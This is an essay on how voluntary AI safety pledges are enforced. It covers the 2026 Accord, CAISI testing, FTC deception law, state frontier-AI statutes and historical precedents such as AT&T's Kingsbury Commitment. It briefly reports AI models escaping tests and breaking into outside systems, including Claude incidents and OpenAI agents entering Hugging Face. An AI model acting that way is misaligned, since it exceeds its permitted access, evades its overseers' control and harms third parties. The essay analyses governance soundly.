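Suppose a developer sets its risk threshold at a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and its new model comes close. The developer can stop, conclude that its safeguards bring the risk back down, or rewrite the threshold and post an explanation. It breaks its promise only if it releases the model while admitting that the risk exceeds its threshold, and no company is likely to do that.

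The wording weakens the commitments further. Companies "will" assess risks and set thresholds, but those thresholds "should" have input from trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate". A company that consulted nobody could therefore argue that consultation was only recommended. The last commitment asks signers to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

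Nobody outside the companies is responsible for checking any of this. Signers promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but each company decides when to withhold information because it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The frameworks are public, though, so an outsider can at least compare a company's thresholds with those of its rivals or with its own from the previous year.

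### Early access for government testers

Under CAISI's agreements, unlike the 2023 and Seoul pledges, a government body does some of the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor. The only points that Wang and colleagues gave for sharing information with government were for these two agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five. According to NIST, CAISI can test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

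CAISI tests the models but does not check whether the developer has kept its promises. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum number of models, no notice period and no penalty. One stated purpose is to drive "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that gets a worrying result can apparently release the model anyway. On these terms, a developer that stopped sending models might not be in breach. The most likely breach would be a leak of confidential information by either side.

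Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, commits developers to even less on paper. The order published by the White House gave federal agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" give the government early access, so the order itself makes access optional for developers. Any duty they have comes from the framework the agencies wrote, which the public hasn't seen. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies on August 4 and said that only those companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

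高 also reports that the framework covers only closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This gap is odd because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards if testers find a problem a week after release, but can do neither once it has published a model's weights.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the first draft gave the government up to 90 days and that companies had pushed for 14. Trump called off a signing planned for May after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, warned him the measure would slow innovation. When the 30-day version came out, Sacks called it "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump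 administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said the White House meant it only for models with a clear jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not for every new version.

A promise that causes no delay places little burden on a developer, which fits the weak threat of legislation at the time. It can still be useful, because if testers get the model while the developer is preparing its launch, the government gains up to a month to warn banks and hospitals about flaws the model can find.

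Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that the arrangement is really voluntary. She told 高 that it amounts to "soft compliance", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. Events in June support her view. One was the export order against Anthropic. In another, 高 reports, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

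Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, raises the same concern from the companies' side. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, he argued that an opaque procedure would let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. He had not yet seen the final order, but the framework's secrecy strengthens his objection. Secrecy also prevents developers from proving that they have kept unpublished pledges.

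### The Accord's four layers

The idea for the Accord came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched it there and then drafted it. On September 29 he signed it alongside President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign. Both of their companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

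Each company that signed the Accord agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess the same controls.
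4. It will designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The company decides what its controls are meant to do, even in the third layer, which looks like the strongest because it brings in an outside auditor. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a developer's only control on hacking is that an employee reads a sample of the model's logs every Friday, the company passes as long as the employee does so, however little the logs reveal. Business Standard points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The signers will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

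The first layer also includes controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Another incident would not necessarily break the Accord, because a company promises only to have robust controls, whose purpose is to stop the hacking. After an incident, it could say that its controls were robust and that this one got past them. This would be hard to disprove because "robust" is not defined.

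The companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised them before, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is less demanding than the 2023 commitments in one respect. The earlier commitments included public reports on each major model, whereas the Accord's auditors report to the company's own directors.

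### The dates set in December

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, after its signers met the government's AI task force, the White House published five dated commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The third column gives the conduct that would clearly break each commitment.

| Due | Promise | Clear breach |
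|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Having no such team, though a company could rename an existing one |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Having no auditor under contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Announcing nothing |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Having no standards, though a company could write very low ones |
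| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Almost nothing, since a company that tried and failed has still aimed |

These are an improvement on the September text. A company without an auditor on January 1 will have broken its promise, with no argument about what "robust" means. But the roadmap is the only item that has to be announced, so outsiders will learn about the other four only if the companies or the White House disclose them. As Stan notes, the commitments also set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire one on December 30, agree on a narrow first assignment and receive the report in 2028.

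The last item is the weakest, and it is the only one about checking compliance with the Accord as a whole. The signers accepted a firm date for hiring an auditor but promised only to aim for a board committee meeting. It is hard to see why, since a company calls its own board meetings. Perhaps some boards had not yet chosen independent members. If the committee does meet, a company's own directors will judge whether the company has kept the Accord.

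### Are pledges like these worth having?

Speed is the best argument for these pledges. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, when Congress was about to go home for the midterm elections. Pledges are also easy to revise, whereas a 2023 statute prescribing particular tests might well have been out of date by 2025. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the Accord tries to balance regulation with the latitude that innovation needs, including innovation in making models safer.

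The companies agree. Sam Altman said that the June order "gets the balance right", and Google's Kent Walker called it an important step forward. This is weak evidence, because a company that had negotiated lenient terms would say the same. Jain's view deserves more weight. He told CyberScoop that the June order is meant to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of a system in which the government licenses every new model. He worries about political interference, and a voluntary arrangement limits what a bad administration can do, at least if it really is voluntary.

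A pledge can also become the basis for a law. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the June framework could lead to more substantial federal oversight. Congress has not turned the pledges into law, but California did something like this with its 2025 statute, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as the Seoul signers had promised to do. The White House's language has also weakened. In 2023 it described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary, while the Accord's signers wrote that "it may make sense" to turn their steps into law over time. A developer comparing the two statements would reasonably think federal legislation less likely now than in 2023.

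Critics say a pledge doesn't change the companies' incentives. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NEPM that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the June order as a step in the right direction but told reporters that the government needs the power to block dangerous releases, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

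Narayanan and Pascal disagree mainly about what would exist without the pledges. If a good statute would otherwise pass next year, a pledge that delays it does harm, as the European carmakers' promise probably did. But if no statute is coming, auditors hired in December are a gain, even with a narrow assignment. In late 2026, Congress seems more likely to pass nothing, which also means that the signers have little to fear from doing the minimum.

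Signers could fix several of the weaknesses without a new law. Each could publish one page by January 31 naming its auditor, the controls the auditor will examine and the audit's end date, followed by a second page with the auditor's conclusion. This would apply Wang and colleagues' third recommendation to the Accord. It would not penalize anyone, but it would give journalists a specific statement to cite.

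## When breaking a public promise is itself illegal

If a signer of the Accord publicly names an auditor that has never examined anything, the Accord provides no penalty. But the company has made a false public statement about its business, and American consumer-protection and securities laws punish some false statements even when they don't enforce the promise behind them. Three states have gone further and passed laws that require the largest developers to follow their own published safety rules.

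### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement from 1983, the agency treats a company's conduct as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
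3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any customer was misled. The false page probably meets all three conditions if a hospital choosing an AI model for its staff could read about the nonexistent audit.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, published by the law firm Kelley Drye after the July 2023 ceremony, argues that a promise to a president can count as a promise to consumers, even though it is less obviously aimed at them. Senior executives affirmed the commitments in public, the White House posted them online, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC has long acted on broken promises in privacy policies and blog posts, and it has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed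 to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary program for moving Europeans' data to the United States. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* takes the same view of the Accord.

A close precedent is Google's 2012 payment of $22.5 million to settle FTC charges. The charges mainly concerned tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser, but one was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code of conduct. Google had adopted the code voluntarily, but it could not claim to follow the code while breaking it.

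The argument is weaker for promises that consumers never see, such as any a developer made under the unpublished August framework. For those, the government would need to rely on other laws. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material matter is a crime, so a developer that gave CAISI an early version of a model and described it as the final one would be taking a serious risk. But a developer that stopped sending models would not have lied.

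Google had to pay because it was already under an FTC order from 2011. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, because the ban is so broad that a company might not know it has broken it. A company already under an order does not have that excuse. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not go straight to federal court to recover customers' money, as it usually had. Companies sometimes agree to pay anyway. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a proposed settlement in which a media company would pay $880,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to conversations through smart devices. According to the FTC, the company was actually reselling email lists.

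### Facebook, 2011 to 2019

Almost eight years passed between the FTC's first complaint against Facebook and a serious fine. In November 2011 the agency accused the company of breaking a series of privacy promises. Facebook had told users that outside apps would see only the information they needed to work, when the apps could see nearly all of users' information. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor.

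Facebook settled without paying anything. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required users' express consent before it shared data beyond their settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years for 20 years.

In 2014 a researcher's personality quiz collected data from about 270,000 people who installed it and from their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in 2015, but most of the public did not until March 2018. Between those dates, the outside assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. An auditor that assesses controls chosen by the company, as under the Accord, could make the same mistake.

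In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook had told users they could limit their information to friends, while still passing it to apps those friends used. It agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. The maximum penalty was then $42,530 per violation. Counting each of the 87 million people as one violation would give about $3.7 trillion. No court would have imposed that much, so the $5 billion came out of bargaining. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it let executives off and left Facebook's business model alone. Investors seemed relieved, and the share price rose on the day the press first reported the amount.

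The new order was much stricter than the old one, requiring Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with personal civil and criminal liability for a false certificate. The Accord that Zuckerberg drafted seven years later has a similar structure, but it requires no certificate and no court enforces it.

An AI developer that breaks a safety pledge today is in roughly the same position as Facebook in 2011, before it was under an FTC order. Google and Meta are already under FTC orders, but those orders concern privacy, so they would help only if a broken AI promise also involved users' data.

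### The 2026 inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic may be at the beginning of a similar process. In late September 2026, the press reported that the FTC was investigating both companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how well AI models can act on their own. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, started the investigation before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also reports that the investigation began in the summer.

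In mid-October the FTC sent both companies civil subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials and content about privacy policies. The marketing matters for a deception case because investigators can compare a company's statements to customers with its own records. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the inquiry may end without a complaint. METR may be more useful as a witness than as a target, since the FTC Act generally does not cover genuine nonprofits.

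Ferguson prefers existing law to new statutes. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he rejects the idea that agents "break loose" with desires of their own and compares them to tools that do what someone tells them. He suggests that the FTC's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could extend to AI developers. On his view, a signer that promised to control its models could not excuse a break-in by blaming the model. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized a task and what limits applied.

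### Promises to investors

Developers also make safety promises to investors. Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule covers private companies too, but an investor who sues normally has to prove that it relied on the statement. When a stock trades widely, courts presume reliance because the market price reflects the company's public statements, a presumption the Supreme Court accepted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Shareholders who never read a company's safety page can therefore sue together if the stock falls when the truth comes out. They still have to show that the company made the false or misleading statement knowingly or recklessly.

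The rules are stricter for an initial public offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if it was an honest mistake. Congress later gave companies a safe harbor for predictions and plans, but excluded initial offerings from it. Both rules matter for Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026. According to NDTV Profit, its prospectus warned of "unknown legal risks" from rogue AI agents.

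A warning must be candid to protect a company. On the day of the $5 billion settlement, Facebook also agreed to pay the SEC $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its data when it knew that someone already had. A developer would make the same mistake if it warned that its models could escape from a test after one already had.

The SEC has also punished false reassurance about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the first of two fatal crashes. The company had said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control software.

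Investor law compensates people who lose money on shares. As with a contract, if a developer skips a promised test and no harm results, there may be nobody with a claim. The victims of an attack get nothing from the shareholders' lawsuit.

### State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

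AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous-capability thresholds, outside assessments, the security of model weights and risks from using models inside the company. If a developer doesn't follow its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

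Even with a penalty attached, the developer can still rewrite its own thresholds, as it can under the Seoul commitments. It has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons, so it could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. This would be harder to hide because the report it must publish with each new model has to summarize the steps taken under the framework.

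New York and Illinois have followed California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires frameworks identical to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the final version, signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The computing and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states.

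| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duty begins** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| **Deadline to report a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
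| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |

The law firm Davis Polk explains that New York divides enforcement between the new office and the attorney general. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the main duties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Illinois's ban on false statements starts in January 2027, a year before the framework duty (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

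The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, comes closest to solving the problem of who checks developers. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Accord has none of these requirements.

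California relies more on what companies and their employees report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that because developers have most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safeguards and publish the evidence, and government bodies then verify the claims. SB 53 helps with verification by protecting safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. These reports may be the most likely way for a company's breach of its framework to come to light.

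A little-noticed clause in California law could make nonbinding federal standards enforceable. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's own rules, and a developer can then choose to follow that guidance instead. If it makes that choice and then doesn't comply, it has broken California law, and the state could fine it even if the federal agency that wrote the guidance has no power to fine anyone.

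### Enforcement so far

New York's and Illinois's framework duties have not begun, and California appears not to have brought a case under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If a court accepted that kind of defense, developers would benefit from drafting their frameworks loosely.

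SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but not in a test designed to provoke that behavior. SB 53 separately requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that had promised to seal off its test environments might still be liable for failing to do so.

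State officials have relied on older law instead. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection statutes. Kelley Drye describes the states' authority over deception as virtually identical to the FTC's.

### Objections

Many pledges are too vague for anyone to prove them false. But Kelley Drye says the FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it gives an ordinary consumer, not as a contract lawyer would read it. The FTC took a similar approach in a proposed policy statement of July 2026, which Holland & Knight summarizes. Under it, a company couldn't correct a misleading impression of its AI with a disclosure buried in its terms of service. Kelley Drye also acknowledges that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested these theories. A court is unlikely to find a promise of "robust" controls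 deceptive without other evidence. The Accord's later promise to hire an external auditor by December 31 is a much better basis for a case.

A promise about the future is also hard to treat as deception, because a company that promised in September to hire an auditor, and meant it, was not lying then. The deception starts if the company drops the plan and leaves the promise on its website without announcing the change. Section 5 therefore lets a developer either keep a promise or publicly withdraw it, which is weaker than a duty to keep it. But withdrawing a safety promise is embarrassing, and it warns customers and legislators in time to respond.

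The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone picked a chatbot because of a White House ceremony, only that the promise was likely to matter to customers. CBS News cites a poll in which eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That is some evidence, but people can care about a policy and still choose the cheapest product. Better evidence is that many business customers ask suppliers about security before they buy. The question doesn't arise under the state framework laws, because the developer owes the duty to the state.

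Changing politics may be the most serious problem for the federal route. In 2024 the FTC put Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, under an order. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, when he was chair, the agency set the order aside as a burden on innovation, after the White House had told it to review its past orders for such burdens. Lina Khan, who led the agency when it pursued Rytr, is also skeptical of the current inquiry. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she points out that Ferguson has said President Trump alone decides what the agency does. An administration that is proud of the Accord may not want to prove that its signers broke it.

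Holland & Knight find that the FTC has backed away from treating AI tools as harmful in themselves but still pursues companies that lie about their products. A broken pledge would be that kind of deception. State attorneys general, such as those in Illinois and California, can also bring deception cases that the FTC has declined, and a later federal administration can revisit recent conduct.

The last objection is that punishing broken promises encourages companies to promise less. A developer with a detailed framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a rival with a vague one. SB 53 limits this problem by listing the topics that every framework must cover. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But SB 53 requires a developer to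 describe its approach to each topic without setting a minimum standard, so a thin answer may be enough.

The evidence on how developers respond is mixed. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to have a framework, which gives companies little reason to water down their promises but also little reason to keep expensive ones. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a framework designed to match all three states' laws. Later, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to go further and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would bind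 every covered developer, including one whose framework promised no such monitoring.

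## Settlements: promises given in exchange for ending a case

Deception cases rarely reach a verdict. Usually the company promises to change its conduct and the government drops the case. The government has more leverage to enforce such a promise than it has under the Accord, because it may be able to revive the lawsuit or criminal charge if the company breaks the promise.

### From investigation to breach

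An agency or prosecutor first gathers evidence that a company broke the law, mostly through subpoenas, and the company's lawyers estimate how a trial would go. As with the threat of regulation, the company should accept any settlement that costs less than its expected loss at trial plus the legal fees and embarrassing testimony it would avoid. The government also avoids the risk of losing, and it can ask for things a judge might not order after a trial, such as an outside reviewer.

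The two sides then negotiate a payment, a list of duties, an end date and a way to check compliance. While the agreement runs, either the company or an outsider reports on the company's compliance. If officials believe the company has broken a term, they normally notify it and give it a few weeks to explain or fix the problem. After that, they can demand a penalty or return to the original case.

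Returning to the case is hard because, three years later, witnesses have forgotten things or changed jobs, and the legal deadline for bringing charges may have passed. Careful prosecutors prepare for this at signing by having the company admit a written set of facts that it can't later dispute and give up any objection that the charges come too late.

### Who can enforce the promise

| | Informal letter | Consent order | Deferred prosecution agreement | Corporate integrity agreement |
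|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who accepts the promise** | An official, sometimes the president | An agency or a court | Prosecutors | The health department's inspector general |
| **Who decides that the company broke it** | Whoever holds the office | A court | Prosecutors, usually alone | The inspector general, with a right of appeal |
| **What follows** | A lawsuit over the original conduct | Penalties per violation, or contempt of court | Trial on the original charge, using the company's admissions | Fixed daily penalties, then exclusion from Medicare |
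| **Usual length** | None stated | Up to 20 years at the FTC | About three years | Five years |

A consent order creates a new duty the government can enforce, whereas an informal letter leaves it with only the case it already had. But judges read consent orders narrowly. In *United States v. Armour* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a court must find the meaning of a consent decree in its text, not in one side's goals, so loose wording favors the company. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonably designed" data security program, because no judge could tell what would violate it. LabMD had fought its case instead of settling, but the FTC responded by writing more specific duties into its settlements as well.

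Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and ask the judge to put it on hold. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they never file a charge, or they withdraw it at the start. Judges have little say in these agreements. In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about the aerospace company Fokker Services that a judge could not reject a deferred prosecution agreement for being too lenient. So if prosecutors lose interest, nobody else can enforce the agreement, including the victims.

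Corporate integrity agreements come closest to continuing supervision. They usually follow a case about false billing or illegal marketing. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services agrees not to exclude the company from Medicare and other federal health programs. In return, the company agrees for five years to employ a compliance officer, report violations, and pay an independent review organization to examine its claims or sales practices. A company that misses a duty commonly owes a stipulated penalty of $1,000 to $2,500 a day.

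The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 650 such agreements between 2005 and 2017. The inspector general had imposed fixed penalties about 40 times and excluded four companies. The nursing and hospice company Kindred paid one of these penalties, more than $3 million, in 2016 after inspectors on unannounced visits found that improper billing had continued.

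The threat of exclusion is weaker against large companies. In 2014 the inspector general excluded the manager of Small Smiles, a chain of children's dental clinics, for five years. Pfizer had already signed integrity agreements in 2002 and 2004 when it settled another marketing case for $2.3 billion in 2009. Because a conviction would have automatically excluded Pfizer, a subsidiary with no products of its own pleaded guilty instead. Pfizer kept selling to Medicare patients, who would have suffered if it had stopped. A government that relied on one developer's models would have the same difficulty excluding that developer.

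### Roosevelt and the steel trust

Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in 1903 at Theodore Roosevelt's request. It could demand information from companies but could not punish them, and its power came from publicity. According to *Theodore Roosevelt and the Bureau of Corporation* (2013), the president decided whether to publish its findings, so he could promise discretion to companies that opened their books and threaten to expose them if they refused to stop illegal practices.

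*The Origins of the FTC* (Winerman, 2003) describes the "gentlemen's agreement" that Roosevelt reached in 1905 with Elbert Gary of US Steel, at a meeting arranged by the Bureau's head, James Garfield. The company would cooperate with the Bureau, and the government would let it correct any problems instead of taking it to court. Roosevelt later extended the arrangement to International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery. The banker J.P. Morgan backed both companies.

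The agreements had almost no specific terms. Garfield recalled Gary saying that the company wished to conform to what the government wanted, and Winerman observes that Roosevelt never explained exactly how he told good trusts from bad ones. When the attorney general considered suing Harvester in 1907, the Bureau's new head pointed out, as a "practical question," that Morgan's companies supported the administration's policy. Roosevelt told the attorney general not to sue without his permission and to meet Harvester's representative.

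That autumn, during a financial panic, Gary asked Roosevelt about buying a rival, the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company, from an investment firm close to collapse. Roosevelt answered that he could not advise the purchase but did not feel it was his duty to forbid it, as he recorded in *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles J. Bonaparte* (Roosevelt, 1907). US Steel went ahead.

The following year Roosevelt backed a bill that would have made such understandings last. Companies could register with the Bureau and submit their mergers and contracts to it. If the government later challenged one, a court would ask only whether it was reasonable, and existing arrangements would become immune after a year. The bill met strong opposition, and Roosevelt gave it up. His understandings still had no legal force when he left office in 1909.

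In October 1911 William Howard Taft's administration sued to break up US Steel, citing the Tennessee deal as one of its grounds. Taft was Roosevelt's chosen successor and had been in his cabinet at the time of the purchase. Standard Ebooks' *The Trusts, the People, and the Square Deal* reprints Roosevelt's indignant reply. He denied that the company had misled him, and quoted Garfield, who could not remember US Steel ever refusing information. He also noted that the company's share of American steel production had fallen from nearly 66% in 1901 to about 54% in 1910.

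The falling share suggests that the threat of a lawsuit affected the company. Gary told his biographer that he aimed for about half of most markets because the politician William Jennings Bryan had proposed that figure as a legal limit, according to *The Gary Dinners*. But Gary also invited his competitors to dinners where they discussed keeping prices steady. The understanding did not cover prices, so it gave steel buyers little protection.

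In 1915, the judges in *United States v. United States Steel Corp* all ruled for US Steel, though they disagreed on parts of the reasoning (Buffington, 1915), and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1920. The gentlemen's agreement had protected the company from a lawsuit for six years, but the suit that followed took more than eight.

Harvester got more protection from a consent decree than from its friendship with a president. The government sued the company in April 1912 and won in the trial court, and in 1918 Harvester accepted a decree that required it to sell several lines of machinery. When a later administration asked for a further breakup, the Supreme Court refused in 1927 because Harvester had done what the decree required.

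### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913, AT&T, which owned the Bell telephone companies, had been buying the independent companies that competed with them. The Justice Department had sued over its conduct in the Pacific Northwest, and members of Congress were drafting a bill to nationalize the long-distance lines. On December 19, Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, wrote to the attorney general and promised that the company would sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines.

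President Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, called it "very gratifying" that the company should "volunteer" to adapt to competition. The historian John, in *One Great Medium*, describes the independents as parties to the negotiations. They were happy too, and their trade journal thanked "Santa Claus Bell".

AT&T sold Western Union as promised, and anyone could verify the sale. It also kept to the letter of its promise to connect with independent telephone companies, but *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) explains that the conditions made this promise nearly worthless. It covered only exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although about 95% of calls went shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents a call, two or three times what state regulators usually allowed. Its customers could call Bell's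 customers but couldn't receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent used the offer. One from Buffalo asked AT&T for better terms in 1914 and then complained to the Justice Department, both without success.

The ban on buying competitors had more effect, until officials reinterpreted it. In 1914 the attorney general announced that towns could have a single telephone system, provided that the merged company kept its long-distance connections. In 1917 the Justice Department agreed to let AT&T buy a competitor if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. AT&T and the independents could then trade cities, leaving one company in each. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, gives the number of telephones that changed hands.

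| Year | Bought by AT&T | Sold by AT&T | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 135,924 | 42,645 | AT&T pauses its purchases in August |
| 1913 | 19,187 | 16,617 | Kingsbury's letter, in December |
| 1914 | 23,327 | 1,729 | Towns may choose a single system |
| 1915 | 34,428 | 15,188 | |
| 1916 | 31,290 | 15,849 | |
| 1917 | 131,853 | 10,333 | Equal swaps allowed |
| 1918 | 104,497 | 111,757 | Post Office takes over the network |
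| 1919 | 56,939 | 70,225 | Network returns to its owners |
| 1920 | 41,085 | 8,337 | |
| 1921 | 157,337 | 43,960 | Congress lifts the ban |

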